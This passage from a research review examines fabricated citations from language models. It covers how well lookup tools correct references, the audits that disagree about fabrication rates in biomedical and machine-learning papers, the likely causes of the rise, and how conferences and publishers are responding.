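| Wrong or missing detail, lookup during writing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong or missing detail, lookup after writing | All three models | 49.1% | 21.7% |

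The improvement in links is large, but the final rates leave out the 10% to 20% of links that the tool couldn't classify, often because a website blocks automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead, so another 1% to 2% of all links were probably broken.

The starting rates are unstable too. In Rao and colleagues' main test, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links and 9.4% of Claude's were dead. In the correction experiment, which used a fifth of the same questions and classified links differently, GPT-5.1's starting rate was nearly twice as high and Claude's was half as high.

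GPT-5.1 also gave fewer links in the correction experiment, 11 per question instead of 46. The tool may not be the only reason, because the set-up also differed. But a model can reach a low error rate by deleting references as well as by fixing them, so a full evaluation would count the good references that were lost.

A tool is also not enough if the model ignores its results. In a preliminary run, GPT-5 Nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links did not work.

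Models corrected bibliographic details better when the lookup happened after they had finished writing. When GPT-5 and Claude called clibib while searching and writing, they fixed 43% of the original errors but introduced errors into 4.8% of the details that had been correct. In the other version, software fetched the record after the model had finished, and the model then compared its entry with the record field by field. This fixed 52% of the errors across all three models and introduced errors into 0.8% of the correct details.

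The second version had an unfair advantage, however, because the software looked up each paper by the link or DOI in the researchers' own data. In real use it would have only what the model had written. The researchers had also used clibib to build much of the answer key, so the corrections and the key came partly from the same source. The version in which models had to find the identifier themselves is a better guide to real use, and it still raised GPT-5's share of fully correct entries from 46% to 69%.

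Lookup helped much less when the model started with the wrong paper. Lookup during writing corrected 49% of missing details but only 18% of invented ones and 15% of those taken from another source, probably because searching with the wrong identifier returns the wrong record.

Shin and colleagues used a language model to check 270 references that experts had already judged. Yesil Science reports that the model caught 60 of the 62 references with problems and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208. That is far better than most of the tools discussed earlier, but all 270 references were from cardiology, and nearly a quarter had problems.

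Repairing a reference can also hide the original failure. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi compared six systems that write medical research papers and found fabrication rates from 2.9% to 36.8%. Adding a step that checks and replaces references raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. A review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, objects that the replacements only had to exist in Crossref or PubMed and were not checked for relevance to the claims. If software replaces an invented study with the nearest real one, that study may not support the sentence that cites it.

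Rao and Callison-Burch's system has some protection against this. It rejects any record whose title has a similarity below 0.3 to the one it is looking for. For the remaining records, the model decides whether the two entries describe the same paper. But 0.3 is a very low threshold, so the result depends almost entirely on the model's judgement.

A lookup can also confirm a work that does not exist, if the database lists it only because other papers cite it. A checker that searches Google Scholar for the untraceable hardware Trojan paper will find an exact title match. The false AugMix title has 220 citations on Google Scholar, according to Xu and colleagues. A repair tool that relied on such a record could replace the correct title with the false one.

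Records that publishers deposit are safer, since a publisher normally creates one only for something it has published. A checker that uses Google Scholar can reduce the risk by ignoring entries without a publisher's page or full text, but it will then wrongly reject some real works, particularly old books and local reports that exist online only as citations.

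## How many fabricated references reach published papers

Audits of published papers measure how many fabricated references get past authors, reviewers and editors, and their results for 2025 vary widely. One audit found a fabricated reference in about 0.2% of the biomedical papers it checked, while another found at least two in about 5% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference. The results of two audits of the same biomedical archive differ by a factor of more than 20.

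Some researchers flag individual references and judge whether each one is fabricated. Others measure the baseline excess, which is the rise in unmatched references above the level before language models were widely used. This second method does not identify which references are fabricated.

### Flagging individual references

Topaz and colleagues published the largest audit of individual references, *Fabricated citations*, as a letter to The Lancet in May 2026. They took 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to February 2026 from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers. HealthDay (2026) reports that 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references in these papers had a PubMed number, and that the researchers excluded the other 23%.

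CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a check in which software looked up the record for each reference's PubMed number and compared it with the details in the citing paper. The software filtered out false alarms, then searched for the remaining mismatches in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the four had the work, and as a reference error if the work existed under a different number.

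The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. That is one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 880, but the rate rose steeply over the period:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The last column counts references, not papers, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. One paper in 277 is 36 per 10,000, so affected papers in early 2026 averaged about 1.6 fabricated references each.

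About 91% of the software's flags were correct, based on a check of 500 records. The researchers did not estimate what share of fabrications the software caught, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The count could therefore be far too low. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, objected that the letter gives few details of how the AI part of the check worked.

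### Measuring the excess

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, the social science repository SSRN and a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, reports that the check compared only titles and left out the 18.2% of references that had none.

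Their software searched for each title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences and missing subtitles, and matched 95.1% of references. GPT-4o-mini then removed non-academic sources, such as news articles, and corrected badly parsed titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the software searched Google Scholar and accepted any title that had a paper record there or at least three mentions in other works.

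The references still unmatched after this are fabrications, real works missing from the databases, or parsing errors. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the unmatched share was low and fairly steady. Zhao and colleagues treat that level as their checker's error rate and attribute the later rise to language models.

They estimate the rise with a regression, which can be written as

$$U_{ijt} = \alpha + \epsilon_t + \gamma_j + \eta_{ijt}$$

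$U_{ijt}$ is 1 if reference $i$, to a work in venue $j$, is unmatched in month $t$, and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha$ is a constant, $\gamma_j$ allows for venues whose works are harder to match, and $\eta_{ijt}$ is random error. The excess, $\epsilon_t$, is the increase since November 2022 in the probability that a reference to a given venue is unmatched.

The venue term matters because the mix of venues that authors cite changes. Suppose the software fails to match 0.1% of journal articles and 1% of conference papers, and the share of references that go to conference papers grows from 10% to 20%. The overall unmatched share then rises from 0.19% to 0.28%, even with no fabrications. Because the regression compares each venue with itself, this rise doesn't count as excess.

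Multiplying the excess by the number of references in a month gives an estimated count of fabrications. These are the results for August 2025, the last month of data:

| Collection | Excess | Estimated fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central count implies about 3 million references in one month, roughly ten times the sample's monthly average, so the researchers evidently scaled it up to the whole archive. SSRN has the highest rate but the weakest data. Its count implies only about 40,000 references that month, compared with a monthly average of nearly 400,000. The mix of SSRN manuscripts with recorded references may have changed, and that alone could raise the unmatched share. However, Zhao and colleagues found a similar rise when they kept only social science papers.

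The paper's best-known figure is 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 across the four collections. The data end in August, and the paper projects the rest of the year from an exponential curve fitted to the monthly counts. Even if the monthly total had stayed at August's 12,738, the last four months would contribute about 51,000, so over a third of the annual figure is a projection. PubMed Central accounts for 64% of the August total, so the annual figure also depends heavily on the collection where the two methods disagree.

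### The disagreement over PubMed Central

Both groups counted a reference as fabricated if no work has its title, and both saw the sharpest rise begin in mid-2024. But their estimates of the rate differ greatly. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so the excess of 0.27% in August 2025 implies about 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of that year.

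The real gap is a little smaller, because the 0.27% applies only to references with titles. If references in PubMed Central papers lack titles as often as references across the four collections do, the estimate falls to about 1,100 per 10,000, which is still 22 times as high.

The most likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed number. If fabrications were equally common among the references they excluded, including those would raise their rate only from 51 to 66. But a nonexistent work has no PubMed number of its own. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argued that publishers or PubMed Central, rather than authors, add most of these numbers by matching references to records. If so, a fabrication would usually get no number and go unchecked. It would be checked only if the software wrongly matched it to a real paper, or if a language model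 had supplied a number that the author kept.

The commenter offers no data on how publishers add the numbers, but few citation styles call for them, so the explanation is plausible. Let $a$ be the share of fabricated references that carry a PubMed number and $s$ the share of those that the software catches. Since 91% of the flags were correct, the actual rate per 10,000 papers would be

$$\frac{0.91 \times 51.3}{a\,s}$$

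This equals 1,100 if $a\,s$ is about 4%, for example if one fabrication in ten had a PubMed number and the software caught about 40% of those. Both values are guesses, but they are not extreme.

The excess could also be too high, because the share of unmatched references can rise for reasons other than fabrication. Recent references have had less time to accumulate citations. If an obscure report appears on Google Scholar only because other papers cite it, the software accepts it after three citations. A report first cited in August 2025 has had only months to reach three, compared with years for one first cited in 2021. Databases also take time to index new papers. Zhao and colleagues found a similar rise when they required only two citations, but this doesn't fully remove the problem.

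Language models can also reword the titles of real papers. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, point out that authors who use a model to format a reference list may not notice the changes. The reworded titles are metadata errors, but the references may fail a title check and add to the excess.

Hand checks suggest that such problems can't explain most of the gap. Eight students looked for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. If the share of unmatched references in PubMed Central was 0.1% before ChatGPT, for example, an excess of 0.27% would mean that about 73 of the 100 from that collection were fabricated. Topaz and colleagues' rate would mean that only about three were. Zhao and colleagues report that the results were broadly consistent with their own estimates.

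The major language-processing conferences provide another test of the excess method. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, including workshops. The researchers' software looked at references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences and flagged 4,104 whose titles matched no record closely enough. The researchers then checked the flagged references by hand, but stopped at the first fabrication in each paper, so they could estimate the share of papers with a fabricated reference but not the share of references that were fabricated.

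| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a flagged reference | 14.30% | 18.06% | 3.76 points |
| Papers with a confirmed fabrication | 0.28% | 2.59% | 2.31 points |

Attributing the whole increase in flags to fabrication would have overestimated fabrication by about 60%. The true error may be smaller, because Sakai and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. If the PubMed Central estimate were too high by the same proportion, correcting it would lower the rate from 1,100 fabricated references per 10,000 papers to about 700, still more than 13 times Topaz and colleagues' rate.

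Nature's news team also found more affected papers than we would expect from Topaz and colleagues' rate. Working with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking tools, it sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Grounded AI's software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and journalists checked the top 100. Naddaf and Quill report that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. Of the rest, 22 cited only real works and 13 were unclear.

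Nature found invalid references in about 1.6% of its sample of 4,000 papers. At Topaz and colleagues' 2025 rate of one paper in 458, only nine would be affected. The samples differ, since Nature's covered every subject its five publishers handle, but the journalists checked only 100 papers and the software had rated a few hundred more as risky. Nature also applied the 1.6% to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 and estimated that more than 110,000 contain invalid references. That estimate is rougher because it assumes that five large publishers are typical of all the others.

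Topaz and colleagues' count is therefore best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is probably somewhat too high but much closer to the true rate. Running both checkers on the same papers, with and without PubMed numbers, would show how much each factor contributes.

### Three audits of NeurIPS

The NeurIPS machine learning conference has also had several audits, with results that look more alike than they are:

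| Audit | Papers | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 from 2025 | 100 listed references in about 1% of papers |
| Xu and colleagues | 20,387 from 2020 to 2025 | at least one invalid reference in 1.51% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | papers from 2025 | at least two likely fabrications in about 5% of papers |

The 100 references in the top row, which Ansari later classified, come from *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues. The company that published this report also sells the checker they used. The report gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, and Ansari also counts 53. The company says it found hundreds of such references but lists only 100 that nobody had reported before, so the list can give only a minimum for the conference, not a rate.

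Xu and colleagues' figure of 1.51% covers six years. They don't give a separate rate for NeurIPS 2025, but across all eight conferences they studied, 1.61% of the 2025 papers (about 235) had an invalid reference, up from an average of 0.89% in 2020 to 2024. Even if all of these had been NeurIPS papers, they would make up only 4.4% of the conference's 5,287 papers.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found in *Phantom References* that about one in 20 NeurIPS 2025 papers, or roughly 260, had at least two likely fabricated references. Xu and colleagues found only 68 papers with two or more invalid references in all eight conferences over six years. Neither chance nor a difference in years can explain the gap between the two results.

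Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies treat wrong author lists. Russinovich and colleagues count a reference with a real title but a substantially wrong author list as fabricated, though they ignore small name variants and differences in year or venue. Xu and colleagues' title check accepts such references, which made up 17 of the 30 fabrications in Denny and colleagues' computing education audit.

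False alarms may account for some of the rest. Russinovich and colleagues used RefChecker, which searches several databases and then the web for any reference it can't resolve. A tool of that name flagged half of the good references in Badalova and Mayr's test. If it is the same tool, the web search must remove nearly all of these errors, because Russinovich and colleagues report reference-level rates usually below 1%. But even a false-alarm rate of 0.9% would put at least two false flags in about 5% of papers if each had 39 references, the average in Xu and colleagues' audit.

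Russinovich and colleagues found that the rate rose at several conferences after ChatGPT's release. A constant false-alarm rate can't explain that rise, so some of their flags must reflect a real change. Other computing conferences had similar rates in 2025. The highest among the language-processing meetings was 3.7% of papers, at EMNLP. Naddaf and Quill also cite an analysis of four other 2025 computer science conferences, in which 2% to 6% of papers had reworded titles or references the researchers couldn't trace. A rate of several percent at NeurIPS is therefore plausible, but a hand check of a random sample of RefChecker's flags would be much better evidence.

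### A hand-checked count in a small field

Denny and colleagues used the strictest rules of any of these audits. They started with 113,588 references from 5,225 computing education publications from 2021 to April 2026, and found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. They found none from 2021 to 2024 using the same rules, which is good evidence that most of the 30 came from language models.

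Fabricated references at the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's largest conference, rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The 17 were in seven papers, and the researchers put the share of affected papers in 2026 at 2.3%. These numbers are small enough that one paper can change them noticeably. A single paper at another conference contained seven of the 30 fabricated references.

The total is also a minimum. Almost 74,000 of the references matched no record in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, often because they cited work published elsewhere. The researchers looked further at only the 904 that appeared to cite computing education venues, so they would have missed an invented psychology paper.

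### Whether a few papers contain most of the fabrications

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* finds that fabricated references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few thoroughly unreliable ones. Editors therefore can't remove most of them by catching only the worst papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points.

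Other audits also found that most affected papers have only one or two fabricated references. The share was 91% in Topaz and colleagues' audit. In Xu and colleagues' audit, nearly 89% of affected papers had just one invalid reference, and none had more than nine. Authors copied some of those single errors, such as the wrong AugMix title, from elsewhere.

A small group of papers can contain a large share of the fabrications. In Topaz and colleagues' audit, the 246 papers with three or more fabricated references were 9% of the affected papers but, based on the totals, contained between 18% and 37% of the fabrications. In one of them, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. One NeurIPS paper contains 13 of the 100 references on GPTZero's list, and 11 of the 13 fabrications İlter found were in two papers.

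A check that misses most fabrications will also make clusters look like isolated errors. Suppose a paper has ten fabricated references and the software has a 5% chance of catching each one. It will find none of them 60% of the time. When it flags the paper, it will find only one or two fabrications 97% of the time. If Topaz and colleagues' software missed as many as the comparison with Zhao and colleagues suggests, many of the papers in which it found one or two could contain several more.

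Zhao and colleagues' figures also suggest some clustering of unmatched references within papers. The share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The 2-point rise must be in bioRxiv or PubMed Central, because the other two collections had larger rises. In bioRxiv and PubMed Central, the excess in August 2025 was about 0.17 and 0.14 references per paper. If all of the excess was in the additional 2% of papers, each of them would have roughly seven to nine unmatched references. This estimate is rough because the 2-point rise may cover a different period from the August figures, and some of the excess may be in papers that already had an unmatched reference.

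The same authors can also spread fabrications across several papers. CIDRAP describes a pair who were the core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers had 15 fabricated references in total, on subjects from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues regard this as consistent with a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Each paper had only one or two fabrications on average, so counting fabrications paper by paper would not show the connection.

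The evidence supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the problem extends well beyond a few papers full of invented references, but it doesn't show that fabrications are spread evenly. Sakai and colleagues found that papers with more flagged references were more likely to contain a fabrication. They confirmed at least one fabrication in 5% of papers with a single flag, 41% of those with three, and all ten papers with nine or more. An editor with little time should therefore start with the papers that have several flags, although about two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two.

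### Citation-only records

Zhao and colleagues counted references for which Google Scholar had no paper, only a citation record (which exists because other papers cite the work) or another paper containing the exact title. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections.

The increase doesn't establish that authors are copying one another's fabrications, because Google Scholar can create a record from the paper that contains the fabricated reference. More fabrications will therefore produce more records even if nobody repeats them. Partly for this reason, Zhao and colleagues required three mentions before accepting a title. But some copying seems to happen. HealthDay quotes Topaz as saying that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references, and that some appear in systematic reviews.

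If enough papers repeat a fabrication, Zhao and colleagues' software will accept it as real and leave it out of the excess. Audits that rely on these records may therefore miss more fabrications over time. Publishers have corrected few of the papers that contain these fabrications. According to Retraction Watch, by the time of the audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues identified.

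## Why published rates rank fields differently from model rates

When researchers ask models for references, fabrication rates are low in AI and language processing. The models Naser tested fabricated least in that domain, and Xu and colleagues found the lowest rate in computation and language, out of 40 computer science areas. The order is different in published papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports markedly higher rates in social science and computer science than in other fields, including medicine and biology.

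This ranking depends partly on which collection was used for each field. Zhao and colleagues estimated rates for social science from SSRN manuscripts, for computer science, mathematics and physics from arXiv preprints, and for medicine, biology and environmental science from journal articles in PubMed Central. SSRN had the weakest data of the three, so social science's top position is uncertain. Mathematics and physics are also hard to place, because the check needs a title and some fields omit titles from their references.

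The gap between computer science and biology is better supported, because it also appears among preprints. In August 2025, the excess of unmatched references was 0.21% on bioRxiv and 0.39% on arXiv, and computer science was high compared with the rest of arXiv.

### Three factors

A fabricated reference reaches a published paper only if an author takes it from a model and nobody removes it. Let $u$ be the share of references that authors take from a model, $f$ the share of those that are fabricated and $s$ the share of fabrications that survive checking by authors, moderators, reviewers and editors. The published rate is then approximately

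$$R = u\,f\,s$$

Prompted audits measure only $f$. A field with a low $f$ can still have a high published rate if its researchers use models more or check less.

Even a small share of references taken from models, $u$, can explain arXiv's rate of 0.39%. If models fabricate 30% of the references they supply and half of the fabrications survive, $u$ is 0.0039 / (0.3 × 0.5), or 2.6%. ArXiv papers in the audit have about 30 references each, so that is less than one model-supplied reference per paper on average.

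The same formula gives the difference in behaviour needed to reverse the ranking. Suppose one field has Naser's fabrication rate for AI (26.6%) and arXiv's published rate, while another has Naser's rate for biomedicine (39.4%) and PubMed Central's published rate (0.27%). The product of $u$ and $s$ would have to be about 2.1 times as high in the first field as in the second. Researchers in the first field could plausibly take about twice as many references from models, or take 50% more and miss 40% more of the fabrications.

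The relevant $f$ is the rate in researchers' actual use, which can differ from the rate in an audit. AI researchers cite a lot of recent work, and models fabricate more when asked for recent papers, so $f$ for AI may be higher than the audited rate. Naddaf and Quill note that researchers also use models to format bibliographies. A model that reformats a list of real papers starts with the right titles and should produce far fewer fabrications than one asked to suggest papers.

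Web search can lower $f$ so much that the published rates become hard to explain. If $f$ were 1% and half of the fabrications survived, authors would have to take 78% of all arXiv references from models to produce a rate of 0.39%. If $f$ were under 0.2%, as in the cardiology test of models with search, they couldn't reach that rate even by taking every reference from models. Most published fabrications therefore probably come from models without search, or from models with search that fabricate much more than the best ones.

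### How much researchers use models

Nobody has measured $u$ directly. Zhao and colleagues instead used the wording of abstracts to estimate how much of each arXiv subfield's writing involved language models. Subfields with more AI writing had more fabricated references. The correlation was 0.44, so differences in AI writing account for about a fifth ($0.44^2 \approx 0.19$) of the variation in fabrication rates between subfields. Individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had higher rates.

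The wording of an abstract only roughly indicates where the references came from. In Xu and colleagues' survey of computer science researchers, 75 of the 86 who answered the question used AI tools for research. All but one of those 75 used them to polish text, but only 13 said they cited papers suggested by AI without reading them. An abstract's wording therefore doesn't distinguish the many authors who use a model for editing from the few who rely on it for references, which probably weakens the correlation.

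Xu and colleagues also report a larger increase in invalid references at AI conferences than at security conferences, and suggest that AI researchers adopted the tools earlier. But they compared counts, and the AI conferences published about ten times as many papers as the security conferences in 2025. One would expect a larger increase in the count even if both groups used models equally.

Less experienced authors are more likely to publish fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing such references with other papers from the same field and time, and counted how much each paper's last author had published by 2022. Last authors on the affected papers had 62% fewer publications on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. The results were similar for other author positions.

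By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. The researchers think this suggests that models help inexperienced people produce many more papers. That may be true, but people early in their careers usually publish more over time, and an author whose affected paper came out in 2025 must have published something that year. A comparison with authors who started at the same time would be more convincing.

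Papers by one author or a small team also had much higher rates than papers by large teams. The difference could come from $u$, if people without collaborators rely more on models, or from $s$, because fewer people see the reference list. If each author had an independent 20% chance of noticing a fabrication, it would survive 80% of the time with one author and 33% with five. The data don't separate these explanations. A field where people mostly write alone, as in much of the humanities, could have a high published rate for either reason.

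### Who checks the references

In Xu and colleagues' survey, 91.5% of the 94 researchers who gave valid responses said authors were primarily responsible for accurate citations, and 2.1% said publishers were. Yet 41.5% of the same group copied reference entries without checking them. Among the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one.

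The reviewer figures come from a small group, and the Wilson interval for 23 out of 30 runs from 59% to 88%. The researchers recruited through social media and by emailing authors and committee members from eight conferences, so people who care about citations may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also tended to describe themselves favourably, with 86.7% saying they verified references. Because the survey covered only computer science, it can't show whether researchers in other fields check more carefully.

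Xu and colleagues write that survey participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates. The survey they describe asked people about their habits and did not examine their reference lists, so it can't support that statement.

ArXiv's moderators remove some fabrications, mostly without looking for them. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected and found a fabrication rate of 2.2% in August 2025. They estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references still pass moderation. Together with the 0.39% rate in accepted papers, these figures imply that rejected manuscripts contained about 5% of all submitted references and 21% of the fabricated ones. Without moderation, arXiv's rate would be roughly 0.47%. (This is approximate, since the 78.8% may cover a longer period.)

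Moderation can't account for all the checking in the example above. If half of all fabrications survive and moderators let through 78.8%, authors must be removing about 37% before they submit. That figure depends on the assumption that half survive, and no one has directly measured how many fabrications authors catch.

Journals also miss most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues checked the PubMed Central versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. This may understate how many journals catch, because the sample excludes preprints that every journal rejected over their references. But nobody knows how many of the removed references an editor or reviewer noticed, since authors may have found some themselves or deleted the surrounding text.

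Peer review can't explain much of the difference between fields. If journals had let through 85.3% of the fabrications in PubMed Central's papers, the rate would have been about 0.32% before review, compared with 0.27% after it, and even 0.32% is below arXiv's rate.

A journal's prestige is also a weak guide to its fabrication rate. Zhao and colleagues grouped PubMed Central journals into ten bands by impact and found markedly more fabrication in the lowest band and less in the highest. Rates in the other eight bands ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern. Differences between individual publishers can be much larger. According to Retraction Watch, Topaz and colleagues report on their project website that one publisher's rate was more than 14 times that of the most selective journals. They did not name the publisher because publishers differ in the number and kinds of papers they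 have in PubMed.

### Whether language models caused the rise

The formula assumes that fabricated references come from models, but Xu and colleagues caution that their trend alone doesn't establish this. The case for it depends on four claims:

1. Fabricated references have become more common, rather than real ones becoming harder to find.
2. They became more common after researchers started using models, especially where researchers use them most.
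3. They resemble the references that models write.
4. Paper mills and copied errors can't account for most of the increase.

Indexing delays are the main reason to doubt that fabrications have become more common. They may have inflated the excess in Zhao and colleagues' audit, but they can't explain results that people confirmed by hand. One of the fabricated references in Denny and colleagues' audit gives a real title from a 2023 computing education conference, but lists four authors who did not write the paper and a page number on which no paper in the proceedings starts. The real paper's record already existed, so a delay can't be the cause. A faulty checker can produce an absurdly high rate, as happened in İlter's first audit, but the same fault in every year would not make the rate rise.

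The timing fits the idea that models caused the rise, though not perfectly. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the share of papers with invalid references stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then jumped in 2025. Sakai and colleagues report that EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six language-processing meetings, had half of the affected papers from 2024 and 2025. But researchers were already using models for writing in early 2023, so it is odd that the steepest part of the rise began only in mid-2024.

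Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that generate citations from web content. Xu and colleagues point to agents that can write whole sections of a paper with little supervision. But good search systems have low fabrication rates, so both explanations work only if the tools researchers used were much less reliable or often wrote references from memory. A simpler possibility is that people first used models to edit text and only later trusted them with references. None of these studies recorded which tool an author used, so the reason for the delay is still unknown.

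The correlation with AI writing adds some support, but careless authors may both use models heavily and make more mistakes of their own. Carelessness is harder to reconcile with the content of the references. Zhao and colleagues report that authors named in fabricated arXiv references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match anyone with a publication record. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable real references. This mixture of invented and famous names resembles the output of models, which also tend to cite prominent work when their references are real. A person who misremembers a paper might credit a famous author, but would rarely invent a whole team.

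Some cited authors have suspiciously generic names. A NeurIPS 2025 paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, which Xu and colleagues could not find. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article searched for references with both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors and reports finding more than 300 suspicious articles. One 2025 materials science paper had at least nine apparently invented references, with DOIs that did not resolve. These are good leads rather than a measurement, because some real authors are named Smith or Doe.

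Paper mills existed before 2023, when rates were low and fairly steady, so they could explain the later rise only if they changed what they did. The obvious change is that they started using language models, which would still make models the source of the fabrications. Mills also seem unlikely to explain the fabrications at top conferences. Sakai and colleagues found more than 100 affected papers in the main proceedings and Findings companion volume of EMNLP 2025. Mills may matter more in biomedicine. Topaz told Retraction Watch that fabrications were concentrated among large open-access publishers, where others have found paper mill activity, though the audit covered only open-access papers.

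Copying accounts for some invalid references but probably not the increase. The ten most repeated ones in Xu and colleagues' audit account for 48 of the 739, or 6.5%. Several are slightly wrong titles of older works, such as "On the Systematic Fitting of Frequency Curves", which people could have passed along for years. Copying can also spread references that a model fabricated. In the aarontay blog post *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025), Tay argues that models amplified an existing weakness, and that a tool searching an already contaminated web will pick up false references. On this view, copying and model use overlap as causes because models can also copy false references.

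Language models very likely caused most of the rise. The hand-checked audits rule out indexing delays as the main cause, and neither paper mills nor copying explains why invented papers with invented authors became common only recently. It is much less certain how much of the rise comes from honest authors who didn't check their references and how much from people mass-producing papers. It would help to take a random sample of affected papers and ask their authors how they compiled the references, although some would have reason to lie.

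### Screening before publication

Conferences have moved faster than most journals. ICLR (2025) announced that it would reject papers that used language models extensively without disclosing it, and named hallucinated references as one problem such use causes. Fortune (2026) reports that the conference hired GPTZero to check submissions.

ICLR later said that many submissions had references that cited nonexistent documents or got details egregiously wrong. It rejected every paper with a confirmed case but has not given a separate count of these rejections. It rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds, so at most 4.0% were rejected for their references.

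The language-processing conference ACL checked papers at a later stage, after reviewers had identified many nonexistent references and those submissions had been removed. Among the final versions of papers accepted for 2026, software and human experts found more than 100 that still cited nonexistent literature, which is direct evidence that peer review misses fabrications even when reviewers are looking for them. The organisers rejected all of these papers, whether or not a model had written the references. ACL's executive has since decided that they must go through the normal resubmission process.

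NeurIPS tells authors they are responsible for everything in their papers and that hallucinated citations violate its code of conduct (Main Track Handbook, 2026). Tong and colleagues say the conference also ran automated reference checks in 2026 and passed flagged references to human reviewers, but their source is a Reddit discussion and they give no results.

Detectors of AI-written text don't check whether references are real. NeurIPS ran one of these detectors, Pangram, on the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, and 273 received the maximum score. That count doesn't show how many submissions had fabricated references, because a model can write a paper with a correct bibliography and an author can add a false reference to a paper written without AI.

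Preprint servers and publishers have started to act as well. ArXiv has introduced initial sanctions, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. A Taylor & Francis spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the publisher sends manuscripts with concerning references back to their authors, and usually rejects them if such references make up more than a small share of the total. PLOS said it was exploring screening for all its journals. Neither publisher said how many fabrications it had caught.

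Spinellis would rather change how authors prepare papers than look for errors afterwards. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis proposes that each PDF contain machine-readable details for every reference with a DOI, taken from the agency that registered the DOI. Software could then compare those details with the agency's record and with the printed reference. This would avoid most of the extraction errors that current checkers make, but references without DOIs would still need a manual check. Spinellis doubts that any of this would do much for science, since a correct reference doesn't show that the author read the work. He also suggests that conferences stop expecting long reference lists.

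### Correcting papers already in print

Of the 2,810 affected papers in Topaz and colleagues' audit, fewer than 2% had a correction, retraction or other notice. Some papers were only weeks old when the researchers checked in February 2026, and the publishers may not have known about the problem. The figure therefore shows that publishers weren't finding fabrications themselves, but not how they respond when someone reports one.

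Editors disagree about how to respond to hallucinated references. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue for retracting any paper that contains one, partly because this might make authors more careful. Topaz and David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the response should depend on the role the reference plays. Topaz would retract a paper whose conclusions rest on fabricated references and correct one where they are incidental.

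The strict rule is easier to apply and may deter more people. But most of the affected papers had only one or two detected fabrications, so most retractions would remove papers whose findings might be sound. A correction seems more proportionate for those papers, provided somebody first checks their other references.

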